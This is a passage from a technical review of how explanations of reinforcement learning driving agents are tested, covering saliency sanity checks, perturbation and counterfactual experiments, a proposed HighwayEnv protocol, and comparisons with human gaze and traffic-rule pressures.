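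Correlations computed that way can be misleading whether or not the program subtracts each vehicle's average weight. If it follows the printed formula, which doesn't subtract the averages, two unrelated vehicles whose weights average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05 get a correlation of 0.9. If it does subtract them, seven weights that vary equally have an average correlation of about −0.17 even if no vehicle affects another, because the weights must add up to 1 and one can rise only if others fall.

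Wan and colleagues describe one type of connection as two vehicles affecting each other. If they mean a line with an arrowhead at both ends, their description is nearly the opposite of the algorithm's definition, in which neither vehicle causes the other and a hidden factor, perhaps dense traffic, affects both.

The analysis over time also assumes stationarity. *From Temporal to Contemporaneous Iterative Causal Discovery* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2023) requires the same causal relations to hold throughout the series. If one variable at the time of the lane change influences another five seconds later, then the first variable five seconds before the lane change must also influence the second at the time of the change. A lane change fits this assumption poorly because the ego vehicle has a different leader and follower afterwards.

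The graphs show at most that some weights remained statistically related after the algorithm had accounted for others. Given how the correlations arise, the graphs don't reliably show that one vehicle's weight helps predict another's. Nor do they show that moving or removing a vehicle would change what the agent does.

Nisimov and colleagues were more careful with their own method. They explicitly don't claim that recommendation networks learn causal graphs, and they use the graph only to suggest which films might explain a recommendation. They then delete those films from the user's history, run the network again, and accept the explanation only if the recommendation changes. Wan and colleagues left out this step, although they could easily have deleted the left follower from a HighwayEnv scene and run the policy again. Causal discovery from recorded data is most useful where such experiments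 are impossible, unethical or expensive.

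## Testing whether highlighted inputs drive the action

Nisimov and colleagues tested their explanations by changing the credited inputs, which researchers who explain reinforcement learning agents rarely do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its credit. Forty of these claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

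A map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. The maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. People expect an object's outline to matter, so they readily accept a map that highlights it. On a highway, they expect the car ahead to matter, so a map that highlights that car will seem right whether or not the policy uses it.

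*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of faithfulness. The credits must predict the effect of changing the inputs, within a stated tolerance, and the changed inputs must be of a kind that the network's training covered. The second condition is as important for driving as for language models, because replacing features one at a time can create impossible traffic scenes.

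Even then, the same attribution can be tested in different ways. Sarpong and Commey distinguish *comprehensiveness*, the drop in output when the top features are removed, from *sufficiency*, the drop when only the top features remain. Suppose two cars each block the left lane. Removing one changes nothing, so an attribution that credits only that car scores zero on comprehensiveness. But that car alone would still keep the ego vehicle in its lane, so the attribution does well on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better.

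### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that hardly changes can't help debug the network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same map.

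Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Integrated gradients, the method used in the Aptiv study, gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between the original and new credits fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But with the absolute values of the credits, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization.

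For a linear policy, each feature's credit is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, its weight times its difference from its baseline. Randomising the policy changes the weight but not the difference. Suppose one feature is ten times as far from its baseline as another, and both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first feature's credit is equally likely to be positive or negative, but it has the larger absolute value with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan 10$, or about 94 per cent.

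This could affect the Aptiv results, which probably used absolute credits. The car's distance from the lane centre might also receive more credit during lane changes in an untrained network. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk could have checked by computing the same charts for an untrained copy of the network on the same recorded states. A pattern that appeared in both sets would not be evidence of learning.

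Liessner and colleagues used the SHAP version of DeepLIFT, as did the Genoa group. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that this method's attributions do change when an image classifier's weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of this randomization test depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

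Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the test on reinforcement learning agents for four Atari games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using 1,000 states per game. They examined five methods that cover or blur parts of the picture and record how the output changes. Most of the maps depended on the learned weights, but those from Noise Sensitivity depended little on the output layer, which most directly influences the choice of action. Noise Sensitivity adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions, and when Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer.

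Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. The map may still highlight inputs that don't drive the action.

### Changing the scene

Atrey and colleagues tested claims about what drives an agent's actions by changing the state of the game rather than altering the image directly. Blurring or covering pixels produces images that the game would never show, so the network's reaction to them may mean little. The team used ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, and an agent trained with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO.

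In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the agent's saliency map highlighted a tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the map should also highlight one elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The highlighting was weaker when the tunnel was further left and stronger when it was further right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

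The map could still be faithful, since it is what we would expect from an agent that had learned to use tunnels on only one side of the screen. But one bright tunnel doesn't show that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The experiment also measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't settle what the agent was aiming at.

Atrey and colleagues measured the agent's performance in Amidar, a maze game in which the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. They changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or setting it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps, and averaged the results over 50 samples of 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, so the agent did respond to the score. Yet the highlighting barely changed. The correlations between the change in reward and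 the change in highlighting were only 0.04 to 0.27, so the brightness of the score was a poor guide to how much harm a wrong score would do.

Another experiment, in Amidar, is the closest to driving. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were highlighted when they came near the player. They recorded 1,000 frames and calculated the correlation between distance and highlighting for each of five enemies. They report no correlation, but one enemy had a statistically significant correlation of −0.275, in the expected direction. When they changed the enemies' distance from the player, the correlation for that enemy shrank to −0.028, and none of the five exceeded 0.07 in size.

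Wan and colleagues found a similar link in recorded drives, where the leader in the target lane got more attention when it was closer. Other things also change as the ego vehicle approaches a leader, such as its own speed and the gaps in the next lane. Moving the leader while keeping everything else fixed would show how much of the link is due to distance.

### Showing the agent only the highlighted inputs

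Another approach is to hide everything except the highlighted inputs and see what the agent can still do. Huber and colleagues started with a completely obscured frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of it, beginning with the pixels that the attribution map ranked highest. After each step they recorded the agent's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map is good, this output should rise quickly.

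The researchers also tested random maps. In one version of the test, random colours obscured the pixels and the output was the *advantage*, the value of the chosen action beyond the value of the state. The random maps scored higher than all the methods in the main comparison, both in Frostbite (0.40 against at most 0.38) and in Space Invaders (0.89 against at most 0.87). These differences are tiny compared with the variation between states, but a useful map should have clearly beaten a random one. With black pixels instead of random colours, every method beat the random maps in both games.

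The best methods' scores recovered when Huber and colleagues made the maps by hiding pixels the same way the test did. In Frostbite, for example, one method scored 0.73 when both used random colours to hide pixels. So a single score partly depends on whether the map and the test hide pixels in the same way. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the hidden regions and the values used to fill them among the choices that affect such tests.

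The best method also depended on whether Huber and colleagues measured the advantage or the predicted return. Nearly all the methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which indicates how well the game is going but not necessarily what to do next. The Genoa group's SHAP values for predicted returns may similarly highlight distant cars that help predict the return but don't necessarily affect the choice of action.

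These tests use one frame at a time. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) let agents play while seeing only the highlighted pixels. They argue that most explanation methods identify the inputs that preserve an agent's action, although agents learn to collect reward. For example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same collision and earn the same reward.

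The method trains a second network to produce a mask that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the agent's reward. Gradients can't pass through the simulator from the reward back to the mask, so this second network is also trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average returns of Atari agents that saw only masked images.

| Game | Mask trained to preserve reward | Mask trained to preserve actions | Mask from perturbing pixels | Mask from gradients |
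|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The trained masks did much better than the others, but the test favours them because they were trained to preserve the agent's behaviour. The comparison also lacks returns for agents with random masks of the same size. A network that sees the whole image before it draws a mask could pass on information through the mask's shape, even where the mask hides the object.

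The more convincing experiment used Duckietown, a driving simulator in which a small car steers by camera and earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane. The mask trained to preserve actions highlighted all three lane markings (white on the left and right, yellow in the middle), while the mask trained to preserve reward mostly highlighted only the right white line.

Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time and averaged the returns over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line left the return about the same, removing the left line lowered it slightly, and removing the right line lowered it sharply. They conclude that the highlighting of the yellow line was redundant.

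The yellow line was redundant for the return, but the agent may well use it for small steering corrections that earn no extra reward. In another experiment, removing the line made it harder to reproduce the agent's actions from a masked image, and adding two more yellow lines made it easier. Beechey and colleagues would call this a difference between explaining behaviour and explaining outcomes, so both masks could be right.

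Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-preserving mask still highlighted the line. They take this as further proof that the highlighting was false, since the agent had never learned to use the line. But the agent had never learned to ignore it either, so an unfamiliar yellow line could easily affect its steering.

Yang and colleagues' main method preserves only the reward of a single step, which would be a poor choice for HighwayEnv. In the example with a slower car 30 metres ahead, the crash is five seconds away, so a mask could hide that car without changing the next second's reward. They also describe a version that covers several steps. With ten steps, it highlighted parts of the lane markings further ahead in Duckietown. On the highway, it would need to cover at least enough steps to include the crash.

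A weaker test is whether someone can work out the agent's action from the credits. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) let each input vote for the action it favours most and count how often the winning action matches the agent's choice. In Pac-Man, they noticed that food and ghosts far from the player could get very high credit, so they gave more weight to the votes of nearby objects. This weighting makes the reconstruction more plausible to players, but it assumes that distant objects matter less, so it could penalise a faithful explanation of a highway agent that plans around the second or third car ahead.

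### Finding a change that flips the action

A *counterfactual explanation* is an input that has been changed, ideally as little as possible, so that it leads to a different action. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to HighwayEnv agents whose input is a series of four images of the road. The user picks an alternative action, such as SLOWER, and a generator network redraws the images so that the agent chooses that action.

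During training, the generator is penalized for failing to produce the requested action and for changing pixels outside the salient region. A second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic traffic. Samadi and colleagues report three scores.

- Validity is the percentage of edited scenes in which the agent takes the requested action.
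- Proximity measures the average size of the pixel changes, so a lower score means a closer match to the original.
- Sparsity is the percentage of pixels that changed, and here too lower is better.

The table lists the highway results in that order for agents trained with three algorithms, next to two earlier methods.

| Agent | SAFE-RL | GANterfactual-RL | Method of Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
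| DQN | 100%, 1.56, 58% | 74%, 2.74, 80% | 99.8%, 12.99, 99% |
| PPO | 99.97%, 1.49, 52% | 75%, 2.43, 73% | 81%, 2.33, 89% |
| A2C | 99%, 1.82, 49% | 78%, 3.64, 59% | 88%, 2.41, 89% |

SAFE-RL almost always flipped the action and changed less of the image than the other methods, but it still altered about half of all pixels. In one example, it placed a car in front of the ego vehicle, and a PPO agent switched from IDLE to RIGHT. The new car is the obvious explanation, but faint changes elsewhere could also have caused the switch. Restoring every pixel except those of the new car would show whether the car alone is enough to change the action.

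Samadi and colleagues also trained versions without some of the penalties. For the DQN agent, the penalty for edits outside the salient region reduced the share of changed pixels from 78 to 55 per cent, while validity rose slightly, from 77 to 81 per cent. If the salient regions had been irrelevant to the agent, restricting the edits to them should have made the action harder to flip. This is some evidence for the saliency maps, but a comparison with random regions of the same size would have made it much stronger. The maps come from Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern of activity in a convolutional layer and does not use the outputs. Randomising the layers after it, including the one that chooses the action, would therefore leave the maps unchanged.

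One set of examples starts from a scene in which the DQN agent chose FASTER. The generator surrounded the ego vehicle with cars to make the agent choose SLOWER, blocked the front and the right to get LEFT, and blocked the right lane to get IDLE. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational because it takes reasonable changes to alter its decision. But in the IDLE example, the car was already at top speed and the agent rated FASTER and IDLE equally, so almost any change could have changed its choice. A sensible-looking edit shows only one way to change the action, and a much less sensible edit might have worked just as well.

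### Results from 2026

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests attributions for vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into movements. It ranks blocks of input by credit, replaces the top blocks, and runs the policy again from the same starting point. Its rankings scored 0.81 and random rankings 0.28 on a summary measure where higher scores mean a greater loss of success. A simpler method that removes one block at a time scored 0.78, which is not clearly different from 0.81.

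Keeping only the top blocks gave a summary score of 0.10 for recovered success, compared with 0.005 for random blocks. The top blocks therefore mattered far more than random ones, but they were rarely enough for the policy to succeed. If a highway agent could see only the car with the highest attribution, the result might be similar, because the agent also needs to know which gaps are free.

The sign of an attribution may be less reliable than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effect of each change with the feature's attribution. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the sizes of the attributions and effects had a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.28, but their signs were not significantly related. This result may not carry over to driving inputs, but it is a good reason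 to test sign separately from size.

Some recent driving work still relies on looking at maps of highlighted inputs. *TuringPAI* reports that in one scene, one model's maps highlighted a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user on the front left more than another model's did, and suggests that this may be an additional cue for the planned path. A direct test would be to remove that person from the images and plan the path again.

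### Which driving studies tested their explanations

Researchers have run such tests on driving networks since at least 2017, when Kim and Canny, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network on 16 hours of driving to predict steering angles from camera images. They masked the regions with high attention and kept only those that influenced the steering. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes a method that removes objects from the scene. If removing a pedestrian changes the command from stop to go, the method labels the pedestrian a risk object.

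In work on reinforcement learning agents, Samadi and colleagues changed highway scenes but checked only the next action, not the rest of the drive. Yang and colleagues measured whole drives but removed lane markings, not vehicles. Wan and colleagues drew causal conclusions without moving or removing any vehicles. The main findings of Liessner and colleagues, the Aptiv engineers and the Genoa group come from attribution scores computed on recorded drives, so they don't show what the agents would have done in a changed scene.

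### A test for a highway agent

A better test is fairly easy to run in HighwayEnv, because an engineer can copy the simulator's complete state, change one car and let the drive continue. The following protocol combines the useful parts of the earlier experiments, and its numbers of scenes and seconds are suggestions.

1. Record 200 separate drives and take one scene from each, so that the scenes are independent. Choose a third of them just before lane changes, a third during braking and a third from ordinary cruising.
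2. Compute the credits for a difference between two actions, such as LEFT and SLOWER, and add them up for each vehicle. Write down which vehicle has the largest absolute total and whether its presence should favour LEFT or SLOWER.
3. Make one copy of the scene without that vehicle. Make another in which the vehicle is 10 metres further away in the same lane, at the same speed. Discard the second copy if cars overlap or if any driver would have to brake hard to avoid a crash.
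4. Make the same changes to a randomly chosen vehicle from the agent's input, and to the closest vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane.
5. Record the policy's output in every copy before any car has moved. Then continue each drive for 20 seconds with several random seeds.

For a policy with action probabilities, the immediate effect of changing state $s$ to $\tilde s$ is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\big|$$

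which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy switches completely from one action to another. For a continuous policy, the change in commanded acceleration serves the same purpose. The engineer should also check the direction, by comparing the change in the difference between LEFT and SLOWER with the prediction from step 2.

Removing a random vehicle measures how much the policy reacts to any change in traffic. Suppose removing the most credited vehicle changes the chosen action in 30 per cent of scenes and removing a random one changes it in 15 per cent, including 5 per cent where either removal alone would change it. With 200 scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 23 percentage points, so the attribution finds influential vehicles better than chance. But if removing the closest car ahead also changes the action in 30 per cent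 of scenes, the attribution is no better at finding them than a rule that needs no access to the network.

The changes must be made in the simulator, not in the agent's input table, so that the simulator rebuilds the table correctly. But removing a car can still change more than one row. If the table is sorted by distance, every car ranked below the removed one moves up, and a car previously ranked too low to be included may appear in the last row. Atrey and colleagues call a change with such side effects a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving the car without changing its rank avoids this problem, so the protocol includes both removing and moving cars.

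Removing a car from the road changes the traffic as well as the policy's input, so its effect on the rest of the drive needs to be compared with the effect of only hiding the car from the policy. In the earlier example, hiding the slower car for the whole drive led to a crash and cut the return from 3.53 to 1.22. Removing it from the road raised the return to about 3.87, because the ego vehicle could safely stay in its lane at the same speed. At the first step, the policy received the same table in both cases and reacted in the same way.

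An engineer who wants to know whether the agent benefits from seeing a car should hide the car from the agent's input but leave it on the road. Collisions, hard braking and the smallest time to collision are worth recording alongside the return, because a reward formula can miss dangerous driving.

The change should also match the attribution's baseline. Removing a car suits credits measured against an empty road. For SHAP values measured against average traffic, the engineer should instead replace the car with typical ones from other scenes, again only where they fit. If removing the most credited car has no effect, the engineer should try removing the two most credited cars together before rejecting the attribution, because either one alone may be enough to keep the ego vehicle in its lane.

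## Human gaze and traffic rules as standards for comparison

The Aptiv engineers compared their agents with the expectations of five colleagues, who published no numbers in advance. Two other standards depend less on the opinions of a few people. One is where people look while doing the same task, and the other is a set of traffic rules written as formulas, which a program can apply to every decision.

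### Gaze in video games

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with human attention in six Atari games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. They made each agent's map by blurring one small region of the picture at a time and measuring how much the policy's outputs changed. The gaze recordings came from skilled players who played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look carefully. Agents often get into situations that skilled players avoid, so the team trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on recordings not used in training.

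The team compared the maps in two ways. The first is the ordinary correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of human attention on pixel $i$ and $p_i$ is the agent's share. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. Suppose a person divides attention equally between the ball and the paddle in Breakout. An agent that spreads its attention equally over the ball, the paddle and the score gets a divergence of 0.41. An agent that attends only to the ball gets about 17. The measure therefore mainly penalises agents for missing what people look at, and much less for attending to extra things.

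During training, the average correlation with human attention rose from 0.170 to 0.320. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present before the agents had learned anything, presumably because people and untrained networks both respond to conspicuous objects. Similarity also correlated with the game score, at 0.81 on average, but this figure comes from ten stages of the same training, and anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with the score too. A comparison between agents trained with different algorithms is better evidence, and there the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.63 over five games.

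The most useful result for driving concerns the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less like human attention in these frames than in normal play, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human attention than in normal play. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost much as a person would and then ran into it, so a close match with human gaze does not show that the next action is safe. Guo and colleagues suggest using the difference between the games to separate failures of perception from failures of decision.

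### Drivers' eyes

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for driving. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality version of the CARLA simulator while a headset tracked their eyes, and the researchers trained a network to predict their gaze. The reinforcement learning agents received images in which the simulator had labelled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and they controlled only the accelerator and brake. During the first 500 training steps, a penalty pushed one agent's attention weights towards the predicted gaze. A second agent started by imitating the drivers' actions, and a third had no human guidance.

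The table shows the correlation between each agent's attention and the predicted gaze, and the share of drives completed without a collision, all in towns where the agents had not trained.

| Agent | Correlation with gaze: following, left turn | Success: following, left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by gaze | 0.43, 0.25 | 62%, 65% |
| Started from drivers' actions | 0.32, 0.21 | 46%, 23% |
| No guidance | 0.24, 0.18 | 18%, 33% |

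Across the 15 trained agents, reward correlated with similarity to human gaze at about 0.61 in left turns and 0.36 in car following, and only the left-turn correlation was statistically significant. The agents were trained with three different methods, so the correlation may only reflect that gaze guidance raised both reward and similarity to gaze.

Another test makes the role of human gaze less clear. In four scenes with hidden pedestrians or cars, Zhuang and colleagues guided an agent with saliency maps made without eye tracking. It succeeded in about 72 per cent of drives on average, compared with 75 per cent for the gaze-guided agent and 56 per cent for an agent without guidance. Directing the agent towards relevant objects seems to help, and gaze is one way to find them.

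In left turns, the gaze-guided agent also gave cars more attention than people did, 33.5 per cent against 22.0 per cent. The team counts this as an improvement on human attention. That may be right, but it means they used human gaze as the standard only where the agent matched it, and otherwise judged the agent by the importance of cars.

Other recent work uses gaze to build driving systems, not to test them. *FocusDrive* (2026) predicts where a driver would look and uses the prediction to plan the car's path. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier method that gives more weight to the parts of an image where a driver would look. It also lists large gaze datasets that could support such methods, including one with 2,000 accident videos.

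### Why looking differs from deciding

People look at things that don't affect what they do. In similar car-following scenes, one of Zhuang's participants looked mostly at the roadside fence and another at the car ahead. Zhuang's team treats the fence as a distraction and uses the gaze network to smooth out such differences. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of motorised two-wheeler riders in Indian cities, found that over half of all gaze shifts away from an object went back to the road. People seem to look back at the road by default, whether or not anything there affects their next action.

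People also act on things they aren't looking at directly. The same riders monitored objects more through the wider central field of view than by direct gaze. Guo and colleagues add that players remember objects and don't need to keep checking them. Their agents' attention was most human-like with a discount factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.9999, the Breakout agent concentrated on the number of remaining lives, which people rarely looked at. The attention of a highway agent that plans far ahead could differ from human gaze for the same reason.

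Where people look also depends on their task. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4 per cent of their gaze at the road when driving manually but 41.2 per cent when the car drove itself. Several gaze datasets come from people who watched driving videos without controlling a car, which also changes where they look.

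Comparing attributions with human gaze hardly makes sense for most of the agents in earlier sections. Drivers have to choose between looking at the road ahead and the mirror because only a small part of the retina sees sharply. The Aptiv, Genoa and Michigan agents instead receive a list of vehicles, with every position and speed equally precise at every step. An engineer could still compare how long drivers look at each car with the car's attribution score, but gaze doesn't show whether the driver was judging the car's distance or its speed, or whether the car was a reason to brake or to accelerate.

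### Rules as pressures on a planned path

In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) use traffic rules as the standard instead. Their system is a diffusion planner, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a planned path for the car remains. They trained it to imitate recorded human drives, then fine-tuned it with penalties for breaking six rules. It never learned from rewards by trial and error, so it is not a reinforcement learning policy.

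The six rules are to keep clear of other road users, stay in the lane, obey the speed limit, respect the car's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress along the route. Each has a cost $J_i$ that is close to zero when the plan obeys the rule and grows roughly with the square of the violation. The *pressure* of a rule is the size of its cost's gradient with respect to the planned path:

$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial x_k}\right)^2}$$

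where $x_1, \dots, x_D$ are the numbers that describe the path. In a simplified case with a single planned speed, a plan that is 1 metre per second over the limit has a cost of 1 and a gradient of 2. At 3 metres per second over, the cost is 9 and the gradient 6. Below the limit both are almost zero. To make the rules comparable, the team divides each pressure by a typical value for that rule and takes a logarithm.

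Pressure differs from feature attribution in both its units and what it measures. It measures how strongly a rule would still change the finished plan, not how much the rule shaped that plan. For example, if the planner brakes for a lorry and leaves plenty of room, the collision pressure is close to zero, even though the lorry is the reason for braking. Feature attribution could credit the lorry in this case. Pressure also keeps only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show which way the plan should change.

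Computing the exact pressures requires repeated backward passes through the rule costs. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict all six at once from the planned path and the planner's internal encoding of the scene. They kept the planner fixed and used 100,000 stored examples with exact pressures as training data. The network takes about 8 milliseconds, compared with 63 for the exact calculation. It is only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 between its pressures and the exact ones, and it identified the same strongest rule in about 71 per cent of frames. The exact calculation is the better choice for investigating a recorded crash, when nobody needs an answer within milliseconds.

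### Checking the pressures in simulated drives

The team checked the pressures by letting the planner drive in simulations based on the nuPlan dataset. For each moment, they compared a rule's pressure with the worst or typical violation of that rule soon afterwards in the same drive. The table gives the average rank correlation within a drive on the largest set of results.

| Rule | Time window | Exact pressure | Predicted pressure |
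|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2 s | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Lane | 8 s | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Speed limit | 8 s | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Physical limits | 8 s | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Smoothness | 8 s | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Progress | 8 s | 0.34 | 0.32 |

When the team shuffled the pressures in time within each drive, the correlations fell almost to zero, so the pressures contain a little information about risk. Frames that preceded a collision were 1.6 times as common as usual among the tenth of frames with the highest predicted collision pressure.

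The network's average precision in finding frames before a collision was 0.51, which is probably less impressive than it looks. Ye and colleagues compare it with the 2.4 per cent of frames that precede a collision. But if such frames were that rare in the drives used to calculate the average precision, the top-ranked tenth of frames, with 1.6 times the usual rate, would contain only 16 per cent of them, and it could not be nearly so high. Collisions must be much more common in those drives, so 2.4 per cent is the wrong comparison.

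The check also tests whether pressure predicts danger, not whether a rule explains the plan. The time window includes the present moment, so a car that is already speeding counts towards its own future risk. A simple alarm based on the current time to collision might do just as well, but the team doesn't report that comparison. They leave tests that intervene in the scene for future work.

The rules affected the driving. On the hardest test set, the collision score (higher is better) was 92.1 for the version fine-tuned with rules and 88.4 for one fine-tuned without them. Removing one rule at a time from training would show whether each has the effect its name suggests.

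### What a reinforcement learning policy would need

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* checks an explanation against risk without a planner, using a reinforcement learning agent whose reward penalises a short time to collision. Within a drive, the agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with collision risk, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 over the 31 drives in which risk varied enough. Pooling all the drives gave only 0.09, because drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. The Aptiv engineers also pooled their samples, so differences between drives could have distorted their correlations too.

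The pressures themselves are harder to transfer. The diffusion planner outputs a path several seconds long, so a program can measure the path's distance from other cars and differentiate the cost. A highway policy outputs one acceleration or one lane change. To obtain a path, an engineer would have to run the policy forward in a simulator, and the result would depend on the policy's later decisions and other drivers' reactions. For an acceleration, the gradient has to pass through a differentiable model of the traffic. The cost has no gradient with respect to a discrete choice such as LEFT, but the engineer could simulate each action and compare the rule costs.

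Another option is to train a separate critic for each term of the reward. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected return from term $i$ alone, that term's pressure on a continuous action is $\partial Q_i / \partial a$. When the policy takes the best action and is not at full braking or acceleration, these pressures sum to zero. For example, the speed term's pressure might be +0.3, towards acceleration, and the collision term's −0.3, towards braking. Unlike the planner's pressures, these keep their direction and still show the collision term's influence when the action is already good. They would only be as reliable as the critics, and a rule missing from the reward would need its own critic.

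### A current driving model still judged by eye

*TuringPAI*, published in November 2026, uses neither standard. The carmaker XPeng trained the driving model on about 298,000 hours of recordings and plans to install it in customers' cars. The report compares two versions of the model on 436,000 frames and in a simulation suite, with detailed error scores, but it doesn't score its integrated gradients maps. The engineers show maps of the two left turns mentioned earlier and of five other scenes, but don't discuss the other five.

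They also don't specify the baseline image, or how they reduced a planned path of 72 points to the single number that an attribution explains. Both choices could change the attribution maps. Since this model uses cameras, its maps could be compared with drivers' gaze. A simpler score would be the share of attribution that falls on road users.

The version whose maps were more concentrated on key objects works from compressed image data. In the simulations, its average scores were close to those of the full version, but its penalty for lane changes without a gap was 11 per cent higher, which a reader could not have predicted from the description of the maps.

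### A car cutting in

If a car travelling at 22 metres per second moves into the lane 8 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 28, the Aptiv engineers would presumably expect the new car's position and speed to get a lot of credit. A driver would probably look at the car, so a gaze comparison would favour a policy that highlights it. One of the scenes that *TuringPAI* includes but doesn't discuss is a cut-in, and a reader can only check whether the car is coloured.

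The collision rule of Ye and colleagues gives a number. It requires a gap of

$$d = 0.5 + 0.8\,c + \frac{c^2}{8}$$

in metres, where $c$ is the closing speed in metres per second. With $c = 6$ the required gap is 9.8 metres, so the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres too close. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it satisfies the rule again after about 0.6 seconds. If it keeps its speed, it hits the car after 1.3 seconds.

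The gaze and rule standards would judge three made-up policies differently.

| Policy | Match with gaze | Collision pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes because of the car | High | Brief |
| Responds to the car by accelerating | High | High until the crash |
| Brakes just as hard, but only for a lower speed limit ahead | Low | Brief |

The first policy is indistinguishable from the second when judged by human gaze alone, and from the third when judged by the traffic rule alone. The third is dangerous because it would not brake for the same cut-in on a road where the speed limit doesn't change. Using both standards would distinguish all three policies, provided that each policy's attribution map is faithful.

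If the other car cuts in at 28 metres per second, the same speed as the ego vehicle, the closing speed is zero. The rule then requires a gap of only half a metre, so a plan to stay 8 metres behind passes easily, even though the ego vehicle covers 8 metres in less than 0.3 seconds. The RSS formula, with the values used earlier, would require about 69 metres because it allows for the car in front braking hard. A driver would probably look at the car here too, but gaze data does not give a minimum distance. The rule still depends on the judgement of engineers, who in this case chose to use closing speed rather than the ego vehicle's own speed. But the formula is published, so anyone can find the problem and correct it. Using the ego vehicle's own speed in the 0.8-second term would raise the required gap to about 23 metres, so an 8-metre gap would break the rule.
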